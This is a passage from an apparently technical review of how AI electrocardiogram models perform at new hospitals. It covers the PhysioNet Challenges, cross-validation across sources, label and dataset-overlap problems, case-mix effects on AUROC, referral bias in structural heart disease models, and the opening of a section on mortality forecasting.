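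The developers had published no threshold, so the Leipzig team chose 0.047, which gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. At this threshold, sensitivity was 82%, specificity was 77% and positive predictive value was 40%, at a prevalence of 14.9%.

That threshold suggests that the model was poorly calibrated in Leipzig. The sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest at the output that is equally common, as a share of each group, among patients with and without a weak heart. A patient with that output has the same chance of a weak heart as the average patient, here 14.9%. A well-calibrated model would therefore have its best threshold near 0.149. The actual threshold was about a third of that, so a Leipzig doctor who took an output of 0.05 to mean a 5% risk would have badly underestimated the patient's risk.

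As at Mayo, some patients with false positives later developed a weak heart. Among patients with a normal ejection fraction and a later scan, those with a model output of at least 0.033 were about four times as likely to do so as those with a lower output.

### The PhysioNet Challenges

Four hospitals and one network design are a small sample. PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings, helps run a yearly competition that tests many designs at once. In 2020 the task was to find 27 diagnoses that a cardiologist can read from the ECG, such as abnormal rhythms and conduction faults. Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues report in *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* that 217 teams submitted 1,395 algorithms. The organisers released 43,101 recordings for training and kept 23,260 hidden, using some to give trial scores during the competition (the validation set) and the rest for the final test.

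The organisers' score gives full credit for a correct diagnosis and partial credit for a wrong one that would lead to similar treatment or outcomes. It divides the credit for each recording by the number of different diagnoses in the label and the output combined. Suppose a recording's only label is atrial fibrillation and the algorithm returns only atrial flutter, a related rhythm. That confusion is worth 0.5, and two diagnoses are involved, so the recording earns 0.25. If *S* is the total credit, then

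$$\text{score}=\frac{S-S_{\text{normal}}}{S_{\text{perfect}}-S_{\text{normal}}}$$

where *S*<sub>normal</sub> is the credit for calling every ECG normal. A perfect algorithm scores 1, one that always answers "normal" scores 0, and one that raises many false alarms can score below 0.

According to the paper's abstract, the scores of high-performing algorithms dropped by about 10% on hidden test data. The winner's score fell by about that much, from 0.587 in validation to 0.533 in the final test, but the runner-up's fell by 23%, from 0.672 to 0.520. The average drop over all algorithms was 50%. Weak algorithms inflate that average, because a fall from 0.10 to 0.02, for example, counts as an 80% drop.

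The final test combined three hidden sets. One came from a group of Chinese hospitals and another from Emory University Hospital in Georgia, both of which had also supplied training data. The third came from an American institution that had supplied no training data and that the organisers have never named. *A Wide and Deep Transformer Neural Network for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Natarajan, Chang and colleagues) gives the top three teams' scores on each set. It numbers the sets instead of naming them, but they can be identified because only one way of matching the numbers to the sources reproduces the overall scores when each set is weighted by its size.

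| Final rank | Chinese hospitals | Georgia | Undisclosed | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.761 | 0.558 | 0.492 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.639 | 0.412 | 0.520 |
| 3 | 0.852 | 0.649 | 0.396 | 0.514 |

The winner had the lowest score of the three algorithms at both familiar sources and the highest at the unfamiliar one. Ranking them by their scores at the familiar sources alone would have given the reverse of their order at the unfamiliar one.

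Leaving out the length of the recording may have helped the winners, Natarajan and colleagues, who had found it the most useful of the more than 300 features they extracted. The Chinese recordings last from 6 to 144 seconds and the Georgia ones at most 10, so a network could use the length to guess the hospital, and from that the likely diagnoses. The winners also filtered the signals and rescaled each lead, while the runner-up did neither, but three teams are too few to show which choice mattered.

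Much of the overall drop did not come from testing on an unseen source. On average, scores were 47% lower in Georgia than at the Chinese hospitals, although both had supplied training data. The Chinese set had fewer and more evenly balanced diagnoses, which probably made it easier. Perez Alday and colleagues suggest that teams trained too heavily on the Chinese recordings, but the two sources had supplied similar numbers of recordings (10,330 from the Chinese hospitals and 10,344 from Georgia).

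Scores fell by another 57% between Georgia and the undisclosed institution. Some programs failed to run on the institution's data because its machines recorded 300 measurements a second, while most of the training data had 500.

The next year's competition added a second unseen source, the University of Michigan, and doubled the training data to 88,253 recordings. Reyna, Sadr and colleagues, in *Issues in the automated classification of multilead ECGs*, compare each algorithm's score in validation with its score on each hidden test set. The median changes for 12-lead ECGs were:

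| Test set | Supplied training data? | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospitals | Yes | −10% |
| Georgia | Yes | −3% |
| Michigan | No | −14% |
| Undisclosed | No | −39% |

Teams could score up to ten entries on the validation set in the official round, so some of the loss at the familiar sources may come from tuning to that set. Michigan's 14% is modest compared with those losses, perhaps partly because the organisers had chosen its patients to resemble the training patients in age and sex. Testing only at Michigan would have suggested that the algorithms transfer fairly well, the opposite of what testing only at the undisclosed institution would have suggested. By comparison, cutting the ECG from 12 leads to two hardly mattered, changing the median loss on the whole test from 17% to 18%.

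### Two kinds of cross-validation

Developers would like to predict such losses before deploying a model elsewhere. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of doing so on 103,438 ECGs. Four of the five sources came from the 2021 training data, and the fifth was Shandong Provincial Hospital in China. The models were trained to detect 16 diagnoses and normal sinus rhythm.

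Suppose the aim is to predict how well a model will do in Georgia, using only data from the other four sources. In K-fold cross-validation, the developers:

1. pool the four sources and divide the recordings at random into *K* parts, here four;
2. train on three parts and test on the fourth;
3. repeat until each part has served as the test once, then average the four AUROCs.

Every part contains recordings from all four sources, so the network is never tested on a hospital that was absent from its training data. Leave-source-out cross-validation follows the same steps, but each part is one whole source. For example, the network might be trained on the German source and two of the Chinese sources, then tested on the third Chinese source.

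Leinonen and colleagues then trained a final model on all four sources, tested it in Georgia, and subtracted its AUROC there from each predicted AUROC. They repeated this with each source in Georgia's place, and with four algorithms. Two were neural networks based on the winner and runner-up of the 2020 Challenge, and two were simpler methods that used 20 measurements from the ECG along with age and sex. The table gives the average error in the predicted AUROC, with the standard deviation of the five errors in brackets. A positive error means the prediction was too high.

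| Algorithm | K-fold | Leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network (2020 runner-up) | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) |
| Transformer (2020 winner) | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.001 (0.045) |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) |

K-fold cross-validation overestimated performance for every algorithm. Leave-source-out cross-validation had an average error close to zero for three of them and underestimated performance for the transformer. Some underestimation is expected, because each test model is trained on three sources and the final model on four.

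For the residual network, the leave-source-out predictions had an average error of only −0.006, but individual predictions were typically off by about 0.14, which is too inaccurate for deciding whether a model is good enough. With only five errors, the 95% margin around that average is about ±0.17, so the method could still have a sizeable bias for that network. For the transformer and XGBoost, the margins around the K-fold errors are only 0.03 to 0.04, and those results are the best evidence here that K-fold is too optimistic.

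Developers with data from only one hospital can't leave a source out for testing. Leinonen and colleagues trained the residual network on one source at a time and found that cross-validation within that source overestimated the network's AUROC at the other sources. The overestimate ranged from 0.013 when the network was trained on Georgia data to 0.071 when it was trained on Shandong data.

### When hospitals label the same ECG differently

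Part of the drop in performance at a new hospital may come from the labels. The organisers of the Challenges took labels from machines, single cardiologists and panels of cardiologists, and translated them into a common set of codes without correcting for differences in practice.

Zhao, Murphy and colleagues (2021), the runners-up in 2020, checked some of the labels. They picked 100 ECGs that their network had apparently got wrong for left axis deviation, a tilt in the heart's overall electrical direction that doctors can read from three leads. Two clinicians judged the ECGs independently and agreed on 80 of the 82 that both found clear. One disagreed with the label on 47 of the 87 ECGs he or she could judge, and the other on 53 of 91. By their reading, the network had been right in more than half of the supposed errors they could judge. These ECGs were chosen because the network disagreed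 with the label, so the labels as a whole are probably much more accurate than this.

A whole hospital can also use a diagnosis differently from other hospitals. Reyna and colleagues report 7,615 recordings with atrial flutter from Ningbo First Hospital in China, and none with atrial fibrillation. At every other large source, fibrillation is more common than flutter. Ningbo almost certainly labels both rhythms as "flutter", so a model that correctly recognises fibrillation there would be marked wrong.

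*BiMa-ECGSR* (2026), which uses the Ningbo recordings as an external test set, avoids this by treating fibrillation as unknown, rather than absent, in any recording with the flutter code. Leinonen and colleagues left the codes unchanged, so some of the errors they measured on the Ningbo recordings probably come from incorrect labels.

They had to translate Shandong's labels, which follow an American Heart Association standard, into the codes of the other sources. With two cardiologists, they merged several finer categories, such as fibrillation with a fast or slow heartbeat. Sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm, was harder because the standard has no separate label for it. They labeled every ECG marked normal as sinus rhythm. For abnormal ECGs, they trained a small model on the other sources to guess from the other diagnoses whether the rhythm was normal. By their totals, about 3,000 of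 Shandong's 16,858 sinus rhythm labels came from this model.

Leinonen and colleagues seem to have missed another mismatch. The German collection PTB-XL labels 542 recordings as "complete right bundle branch block", a conduction fault, while other sources mostly use a code without the word "complete". The Challenges counted the two codes as one diagnosis. Leinonen and colleagues list only the second code and count no cases in the German data, so they may have trained their networks on up to 542 German ECGs that clearly show the fault but were labelled as not having it.

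Studies can misread even correct labels. *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) reports that in a widely used version of PTB-XL, the columns for three diagnoses are in a different order in the training file than in the test file. Most earlier studies read the columns by position, so they tested their models on the wrong diagnoses. Reading the columns by name substantially improved the results for all three.

When a condition is rare, a single label can determine a test's result. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) tested a detector for an uncommon electrical fault of the heart on the Georgia data, which had two labelled cases. One of them appeared to be mislabelled, so the test could measure false alarms but not sensitivity.

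### Can a network tell where an ECG came from?

Leinonen and colleagues tested how different the sources were by training a network to identify the source of each ECG. It was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always guessing the largest source. A version given only the diagnoses was right 62.5% of the time.

Some of the clues may be trivial. The researchers padded short recordings with zeros to a fixed length of about 16 seconds, so the network could infer the original length from the amount of padding. But most recordings from the German source and the largest Chinese source are ten seconds long, so the network must have told those apart in some other way.

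Such a result shows that a model could use the source to make its diagnoses, but doesn't prove that it does. Flutter is the label for 18% of the recordings in the source that includes Ningbo and 0.3% of those in the German source. A network that recognises a Ningbo recording can therefore raise its output for flutter without using the rhythm. This shortcut improves scores in k-fold cross-validation, but is useless or harmful at a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

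### The range to expect at the next hospital

A hospital considering a model needs to know how well the model might perform there, which an average over other hospitals doesn't show. The Ontario heart failure study instead estimated a range for a new hospital, called a prediction interval. Such intervals usually come from a random-effects summary, which assumes that each hospital has its own true AUROC and that these true values scatter around an average with standard deviation *τ*. The observed AUROCs vary more than the true values because each test also has sampling error.

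Suppose researchers test a locked model at five hospitals and find AUROCs of 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, each with a standard error of 0.01. The average is 0.88. The variance of the five results is 0.0010, and sampling error accounts for 0.01², or 0.0001, of it. That leaves 0.0009 for real differences between hospitals, so *τ* is 0.03. The standard error of the average is √(0.0010/5), or about 0.014, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.85 to 0.91.

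That interval describes the average hospital. For a single new hospital, the formula has to include *τ* as well:

$$\bar{A}\pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2+\text{SE}^2}=0.88\pm 3.18\sqrt{0.0009+0.0002}$$

Here *k* is the number of hospitals, and *t* is a multiplier that grows when *k* is small. The result is 0.77 to 0.99. The model is good on average, but a sixth hospital could find it either mediocre or nearly perfect. (Analysts often transform the AUROC first, so that the interval can't go above 1.)

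More patients at the same five hospitals would hardly narrow this interval, because most of its width comes from *τ* and the small number of hospitals. With 20 hospitals and the same *τ*, the interval would be about 0.82 to 0.94. With three, the multiplier rises to 12.7. The Keio model's three outside results lie within 0.03 of one another, yet the same formula gives an interval from about 0.70 to beyond 1, which is too wide to predict much about the model's performance at a fourth hospital.

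The calculation also assumes that the tested hospitals are a random sample of those that might use the model. Two Boston hospitals, or five data sources of which three are Chinese, fit that assumption poorly.

### Public collections that overlap

Many researchers test their models on public ECG collections, some of which include recordings from others. ECGBench compared the files and found that the 2021 Challenge's training data include all 21,837 recordings from an earlier release of PTB-XL, bit-for-bit identical but renamed. The training data also include recordings from six other public collections. A team that trains on the Challenge data and then reports an "external" test on PTB-XL is therefore testing on its own training data, and can't detect the overlap from the file names.

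Matching recordings by name can miss duplicates even when most names agree. One Ningbo recording, for example, has a different name in the Challenge data than in the original release. Comparing the signals is safer. Leinonen and colleagues first matched details such as age and date, then compared signals, and found 132 ECGs with exact duplicates within the Shandong data. They also merged collections from the same institution into one source before leaving any source out for testing.

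Pretraining can also cause overlap, as it did in the internal test of *PACE-ECG*. The study also tested the model on two outside groups, 10,222 patients from Boston and 1,855 from Atlanta. It used neither group for pretraining or for choosing the model. However, the pretraining archive also comes from a Boston hospital, so a few people may have records in both the archive and the Boston group.

### Training a network to ignore the source

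If networks can recognise which hospital an ECG came from, developers might train them not to. Bektanov (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-Hospital Generalizability of Deep Learning Models in ECG Classification*, tried this on the same five sources using domain-adversarial training. This method gives the network a second output that predicts the source of each ECG. Training improves that prediction while adjusting the layers shared by both outputs to make the source harder to predict. Ideally, the shared layers keep only the patterns that all hospitals have in common.

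The method did modestly better than the ordinary network in several tests, mainly when the unseen source was Shandong or the Chinese hospitals from the 2020 Challenge. A second method, MixStyle, which blends features of different recordings during training to add variety, brought no improvement.

The modest gain is not surprising, because diagnoses alone identified the source of most ECGs. A network that has to remove information about the source may therefore also have to discard some information about the diagnosis. With Ningbo's labels, for instance, a flutter diagnosis is strong evidence of which hospital an ECG came from.

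Bektanov also suggests that the usual way of choosing a network's settings may not work well here, because the validation data come from the same hospitals as the training data. Leinonen and colleagues propose leaving out a whole source for this step too. With five sources, setting aside one for the final test and one for choosing the settings would leave only three to train on.

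## Structural heart disease models and the effect of who is tested

A model's AUROC at a new hospital depends on the mix of patients there, as well as on the model's training and the labels. Models for structural heart disease show how large the effect of patient mix can be. Structural heart disease includes faults in the heart's valves, walls and chambers, which doctors usually confirm with an echocardiogram. Each fault is uncommon, so a model that detects any of them has more cases to find than a model for a single fault, and more of its positive results are correct.

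Two structural heart disease models are EchoNext, from Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian, and PRESENT-SHD, from Yale. Researchers have tested each model at other hospitals in the group that built it and at sites outside that group.

### Two definitions of structural heart disease

*An Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening* (Dhingra, Aminorroaya and colleagues, 2024) describes PRESENT-SHD, a model built from 261,228 ECGs of 93,693 patients at Yale New Haven Hospital. Six neural networks take an image of the ECG as input, and a set of decision trees combines their outputs with the patient's age and sex. A patient counts as having structural heart disease if they have an ejection fraction below 40%, at least mild-to-moderate disease of the aortic or mitral valve, or a heart wall thicker than 1.5 cm that also relaxes poorly.

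EchoNext works from the ECG's voltages and uses a broader definition of structural heart disease than PRESENT-SHD. A 2023 conference abstract by Jing, Finer and colleagues, *EchoNext*, lists an ejection fraction of 45% or lower, a heart wall at least 1.3 cm thick, disease of any valve, fluid around the heart, a weak right ventricle and high pressure in the lung arteries. A patient whose only abnormality is a 1.4 cm wall has structural heart disease under EchoNext's definition but not under PRESENT-SHD's. Mild thickening is hard to detect on an ECG, so EchoNext has the harder task, and comparing the two models' AUROCs does not show which is better.

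EchoNext also exists in several versions. The 2023 version was trained on 426,659 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 was trained on more than a million pairs, and a smaller public version, EchoNext-Mini, on part of a set of 100,000 ECGs. The FDA cleared a commercial version in June 2026. The company behind it says it was trained on more than 700,000 pairs (Shryock, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG*), so it may not be the model in the *Nature* paper.

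### Another hospital in the same group

Jing and colleagues trained the 2023 version at five NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, including Columbia, and tested it on 21,421 patients at four others, including Cornell. A third of the patients had structural heart disease. The AUROC was 0.85 overall and ranged from 0.82 to 0.87 across hospitals.

The four US hospitals that Dhingra and colleagues call external (Bridgeport, Greenwich, Lawrence + Memorial, and Westerly) all belong to Yale's own health system. None of their test patients had supplied training data, so the test is stricter than an internal one. But hospitals in one group often share record systems, reporting templates, equipment contracts and some cardiologists. A model can depend on any of these and still do well at another hospital in the group.

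Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, used a similar design with three health systems, in California, South Dakota and Texas. They developed a model to detect low ejection fraction using data from seven sites and held out three others for testing, one from each system. The development data therefore included at least one other site from each test site's health system, whereas in leave-source-out testing they include nothing from the test source.

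In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested the public EchoNext-Mini outside the group that developed it. They ran it without retraining on 45,878 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The table shows their results and the AUROCs they give for the *Nature* version.

| Model | Own hospitals | Other hospitals in the group | Outside the group |
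|---|---|---|---|
| EchoNext, 2023 | – | 0.85 | – |
| EchoNext, 2025 | 0.852 | – | 0.78–0.80 |
| EchoNext-Mini | 0.820 | – | 0.790 |
| PRESENT-SHD | 0.886 | 0.854–0.900 | 0.853 |
| Ozek and colleagues' model | 0.880 | 0.878 | – |

On average, performance fell little or not at all at sister hospitals. At hospitals outside the group, it fell by 0.05 to 0.07 for the 2025 version of EchoNext and by 0.03 for EchoNext-Mini. The comparison is rough because no version of EchoNext has a result in all three columns, but it suggests that testing within the group can miss much of the drop in performance elsewhere.

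A pooled result can also hide differences between sites. Ozek and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.917 at the Californian site, 0.873 in South Dakota and 0.836 in Texas. Each site had only 110 to 125 patients with a low ejection fraction, but even with numbers that small, chance alone would seldom produce the 0.08 gap between California and Texas. The pooled AUROC of 0.878 is almost identical to the internal result only because the higher AUROC in California offsets the lower one in Texas.

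The largest test of EchoNext supported its FDA clearance. According to the FDA's summary, the test included 102,219 patients from four health systems in the United States and Canada, and 34.8% of them had structural heart disease. Sensitivity was 73.7% and specificity 75.2%. The summary gives no AUROC, but those two figures imply about 0.82 if the model's outputs follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the disease. The summary also doesn't name the health systems or give results for each, so readers cannot tell how much performance varied between them. It describes the evaluation as retrospective in one place and the patients as "prospectively enrolled" in another.

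### Why similar patients are harder to rank

In Dhingra and colleagues' test at Yale, PRESENT-SHD had an AUROC of 0.873 in patients under 65 and 0.822 in those aged 65 or over. The AUROC for all patients together was 0.886, higher than in either group, because it also counts pairs with one patient from each group.

The disease was present in 16.5% of the younger patients and 53.2% of the older ones. About 58% of all pairs (one patient with the disease and one without) therefore combine a younger and an older patient, and in most of these the older patient has the disease. Age is one of the model's inputs, so these pairs are easy to rank. The model ranked about 92% of them correctly, as calculated from the published figures. Splitting the patients by age removes these pairs and leaves the harder ones, in which both patients are from the same age group.

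A hospital with mostly older patients would have fewer easy pairs. Suppose 80% of its patients are 65 or over, compared with 47% in the Yale test. If the disease were as common in each age group as at Yale, and the model ranked patients as well both within age groups and between them, the AUROC would fall from 0.886 to about 0.855, close to the 0.854 at Bridgeport. But age doesn't fully explain the differences between the Yale hospitals, since the AUROC was highest at Greenwich, where half the patients had the disease.

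In the other studies, AUROCs were also lower within groups of patients than overall. Jing and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.84 for inpatients, outpatients and emergency patients, all below the overall 0.85. In Boston, EchoNext-Mini's AUROC was lower in each of three age groups than in all patients together.

Statisticians call the make-up of the tested group its case mix. A simple formula shows how strongly it can affect the AUROC of a model that is equally sound everywhere. It uses the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's output. Suppose the log-odds follow a bell curve among patients with the disease and another among those without it, both with standard deviation *σ*. Suppose also that the model is well calibrated. Then

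$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Calibration determines the distance between the two curves. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of disease for a patient with output *x* equal a constant plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two curves' heights at *x*. For two bell curves whose centres are *d* apart, that logarithm rises by *d*/*σ*² for each unit of *x*. In a calibrated model it must rise by 1, so *d* = *σ*². The difference in log-odds between a random patient with the disease and a random patient without it then has mean *σ*² and standard deviation *σ*√2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(*σ*²/(*σ*√2)) = Φ(*σ*/√2).

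With *σ* = 1.5 the AUROC is 0.86, and with *σ* = 1.0 it is 0.76. A model whose probabilities are correct at two hospitals can therefore have an AUROC 0.10 lower at the one whose patients are more alike. The formula does not include prevalence, so a sicker population lowers the AUROC only if its patients are also more alike.

The spread *σ* has to be measured separately in patients with the disease and patients without it. The spread over everyone is larger because it includes the distance between the two groups. In the example with *σ* = 1.5, if half the patients are ill, using the overall spread in the formula would give 0.91 instead of 0.86. The bell curves are also only an approximation. For example, if a hospital accepts only patients above a certain risk, one end of both curves is cut off.

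### Telling case mix from model failure

A lower AUROC at a new hospital can mean that the patients are more alike, that the model's outputs are less informative there, or both. In 2015 Debray and colleagues proposed a way to interpret such results in three steps:

1. Measure how far the new patients differ from the development patients. Analysts fit a second model, called a membership model, that tries to tell which group a patient came from. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the groups are alike, and one near 1 that they are very different. They also compare the average and the spread of the prediction model's log-odds in the two groups.
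2. Measure the prediction model's discrimination and calibration in the new patients.
3. Read the two results together. A loss among similar patients suggests a faulty model, perhaps one that fitted its training data too closely. A loss among patients with a narrower spread of log-odds may be due to case mix.

In 2010, Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg proposed a way to measure the effect of case mix. Analysts calculate the AUROC that the model would have in the new patients if all its predicted probabilities for them were correct. The difference between this benchmark and the AUROC in the development hospital is due to case mix. If the observed AUROC in the new patients is below the benchmark, the model's outputs are less informative than they should be.

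The Boston results allow a rough version of this calculation. Otabor and colleagues report a calibration slope, obtained by refitting the outcome to the model's log-odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower one means high outputs are too high and low outputs too low. If the slope is *b* and the spread within each outcome group is *s*, the formula becomes Φ(*bs*/√2). The last two columns of the table follow from the AUROC and the slope.

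| Boston patients | AUROC | Slope | Spread of log-odds | AUROC if the slope were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.790 | 0.93 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| Under 65 | 0.773 | 0.91 | 1.16 | 0.79 |
| 65 to 79 | 0.751 | 0.84 | 1.14 | 0.79 |
| 80 and over | 0.732 | 0.79 | 1.11 | 0.78 |

If EchoNext-Mini's slope was 1 in New York, case mix explains slightly less than half of its 0.03 loss in Boston, and less informative outputs explain the rest.

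The AUROC falls by 0.04 between the youngest and oldest groups, but the narrower spread explains only about 0.01 of that. Otabor and colleagues consider case mix the more likely reason for the decline with age. The slopes suggest that the model is also less informative in old people, possibly because ageing also alters the ECGs of people without structural disease. Ozek and colleagues suggest the same explanation for the fall in their own model's specificity, from 89% in patients under 60 to 72% in those over 75.

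The losses in Boston also varied by condition. The AUROC for a leaking mitral valve was 0.806 in both cities, but for a narrowed aortic valve it fell from 0.859 to 0.783. Otabor and colleagues checked whether incomplete grading of the aortic valve had caused this drop, but the AUROC was almost the same when they used only graded scans.

### Matching patients to the intended population

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, object that a single measure of the difference between two groups still leaves familiar and unfamiliar patients mixed in one result. They recommend starting with the setting where the model will be used.

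If the model will be used only at the hospitals that built it, researchers weight the outside patients to resemble the development patients. Suppose people over 80 make up 10% of the development group and 20% of the outside group. Each outside patient over 80 then counts as half a patient. If the drop in performance disappears after weighting, differences between the two groups of patients caused it. If the model will be used at the outside hospital, its performance on all patients there matters, so researchers leave them unweighted and score those who resemble the development group separately from those who do not.

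They measure resemblance with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's data and then tries to rebuild them. It is trained only on development patients, so it makes larger errors when rebuilding data from patients who differ more from that group. Developers can give the trained autoencoder to another hospital without sharing any patient records, whereas a membership model needs data from both hospitals for each comparison.

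The method was tested on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. A model predicting death within 30 days was fitted to data from four hospitals at a time and tested on the fifth. At four of the five hospitals, the error was larger than in the internal test. Weighting reduced or removed the difference at three of these four. A clear gap remained at the other, which suggests a weakness in the model or a difference that the weights did not cover.

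Their measure of error, the Brier score, also depends on the death rate, which ranged from 2.7% to 3.9% among the five hospitals. This makes some of these results hard to interpret. Errors were much larger for the patients least like the development group, but those patients may also have been at higher risk, which would raise the score even if the predictions were equally good.

For an ECG model, a hospital could weight patients by age, sex, known illnesses and whether they were inpatients, but not by anything that nobody recorded, such as how worried the doctor was when ordering the echocardiogram.

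### When only referred patients count

Most tests of structural heart disease models include only patients who had an echocardiogram, and doctors decide who gets one. The cleared EchoNext product is meant for adults who have an ECG, but its test included only those who also had an echocardiogram within 30 days.

Suppose 10,000 people have an ECG and 500 of them have structural heart disease. A model flags 350 of the 500, a sensitivity of 70%, and correctly clears 7,600 of the other 9,500, a specificity of 80%. The doctors never see the model's output, but they notice some of the same ECG changes. Among people with the disease, they scan 80% of those the model flags and 40% of those it misses. Among people without the disease, they scan 30% of those it flags and 10% of those it clears.

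| | Everyone, ill | Everyone, healthy | Scanned, ill | Scanned, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 350 | 1,900 | 280 | 570 |
| Model negative | 150 | 7,600 | 60 | 760 |

A study of only the scanned patients would report a sensitivity of 82%, which is too high because most of the ill patients the model missed never had a scan. It would report a specificity of 57%, which is too low because doctors rarely scan healthy people with ordinary ECGs. The positive predictive value would be 33%, but among everyone with an ECG it is 16%.

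Referral can raise or lower the AUROC. Leaving out healthy people with ordinary ECGs lowers it by removing easy comparisons, while leaving out patients with mild disease raises it by removing hard ones. Recalculating the predictive value for a lower prevalence, as the company does for two conditions in the FDA's summary, does not correct for referral, because the calculation still uses the distorted sensitivity and specificity.

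The results of a silent trial of EchoNext depended heavily on which patients doctors chose to send for an echocardiogram. Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, an account from the developers' own department, describes nearly 85,000 patients who had an ECG but had never had an echocardiogram. EchoNext rated more than 7,500 of them as high-risk. Their doctors did not know the rating, but 55% of these high-risk patients had an echocardiogram over the next year. Nearly three-quarters of those scanned had structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram.

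Columbia DBMI estimates that scanning the remaining 45% might have found about 2,000 more patients with the disease, assuming it was as common among them as among those scanned. It was probably less common, because doctors had seen less reason to scan them. The trial also cannot measure EchoNext's sensitivity without scans of a representative sample of the patients the model rated as low-risk.

Patients can also be left out of the results after they are scanned. Dhingra and colleagues' abstract gives a prevalence of 19% among 11,023 Yale test patients, but their results table covers only 6,203, of whom 33.6% had the disease. Both figures come to roughly 2,080 cases, so the 4,820 missing patients all had no recorded disease. At the other four hospitals, the table leaves out 45% of patients but, again, apparently no cases. The main text does not explain why. One possible reason is that a single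 abnormal finding is enough to make someone a case, while ruling the disease out requires a report that covers every valve and chamber.

Omitting these patients affects the positive predictive value, which is 57% in the table. It would be about 38% if the missing patients did not have the disease and the model flagged them as often as the other patients without it. The effect on the AUROC depends on how ill the missing patients looked on their ECGs.

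Otabor and colleagues faced a similar choice in Boston, where doctors graded some conditions in only a minority of reports. For a leaking aortic valve, the AUROC was 0.730 when ungraded patients were counted as healthy and 0.634 when they were left out. They treat these figures as upper and lower limits. Counting ungraded patients as healthy made the task look easy because the model gave most of them low outputs. Leaving them out skewed the test toward patients whose doctors already suspected a problem, since doctors tended to grade the valve in those cases.

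### Scanning by protocol in Brazil

ELSA-Brasil, a long-term study of 15,105 public employees in six Brazilian cities, avoids selection by referral. *Utilidade Diagnóstica da Duração da Onda P*, a study of the P wave in the same people, reports that at the first visit, in 2008–2010, the researchers gave echocardiograms to everyone over 60 and a random 10% of those aged 35 to 59, regardless of symptoms.

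Dhingra and colleagues ran PRESENT-SHD on about 3,000 of these people, 88 of whom (2.9%) had structural heart disease. The AUROC was 0.853, with a confidence interval of 0.811 to 0.897, which includes the Yale AUROC of 0.886. The journal version, *Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* (2025), reports the same AUROC. Sensitivity was 87.5% and specificity was 61.9%, compared with 89.8% and 66.2% at Yale.

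The positive predictive value fell to only 6.5%, in this case because of low prevalence. Even with the sensitivity and specificity measured at Yale, it would have been about 7% at this prevalence. The model flagged roughly 1,180 people, 77 of whom had the disease, so finding one case would take 15 scans instead of 34 without a model. By contrast, the Mayo Clinic model missed most of the weak hearts in the Russian population sample at its original threshold. The two tests are not directly comparable, because PRESENT-SHD covers more conditions, uses the patient's age and has a threshold chosen for high sensitivity.

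Dhingra and colleagues report a confidence interval of 86.3% to 88.7% for the sensitivity in Brazil, which is probably too narrow. It matches the usual formula applied to all 2,988 people they scored, but sensitivity depends only on the 88 who had the disease. An interval calculated from those 88 runs from about 81% to 94%.

Public employees may also be healthier than other Brazilians of their age, and the sample contains far fewer people under 60 than the full study. Counting each younger participant ten times would restore the full study's age mix. This would probably lower the prevalence and raise the specificity and AUROC, because at Yale the model correctly classified 86% of healthy patients under 65 but only 27% of older ones.

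## Forecasting death and atrial fibrillation at other hospitals

Researchers can check a forecast only after months or years of follow-up. Hospitals differ in what happens to patients during that time and in how much of it they record.

Patients with similar ECGs may die more often at one hospital than at another because they have more illnesses that the ECG doesn't show, or because their treatment is worse. The risk also changes as treatment improves. In the Ontario heart failure study, the odds of death were 11% lower than predicted after only about four years.

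Hospitals also differ in how they find and record events. A hospital that sends many patients home with heart monitors, for example, will find more atrial fibrillation than one that relies on occasional ECGs. Hospitals can also miss deaths. *Prognostic Significance of AI-Enhanced ECG for Emergency Department Patients* uses deaths recorded at the study hospital. It considers the missing data minimal because only 0.16% of readmissions were to other hospitals, but that figure doesn't cover people who died at home.

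Tests on later patients have an extra difficulty, since the most recent patients have the shortest follow-up.

### AIRE, from Boston to the UK Biobank

In *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*, Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024) describe AIRE, a model that forecasts death up to ten years ahead. They used 1,163,401 ECGs from 189,539 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, assigning half the patients to training, a tenth to validation during development and the rest to the internal test. They did not split the patients by date, so the internal test doesn't show how AIRE performs in a later period.

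AIRE divides the future into intervals and estimates the chance *h* of dying in each one for a patient who is alive when it starts. The chance of surviving *t* intervals is

$$S(t)=(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t)$$

With risks of 5% and 4% in the first two intervals, the chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.96, or about 91%. This design lets the network learn from patients with short follow-up. A patient last seen alive at three years counts as a survivor for those three years and then drops out of the calculation.

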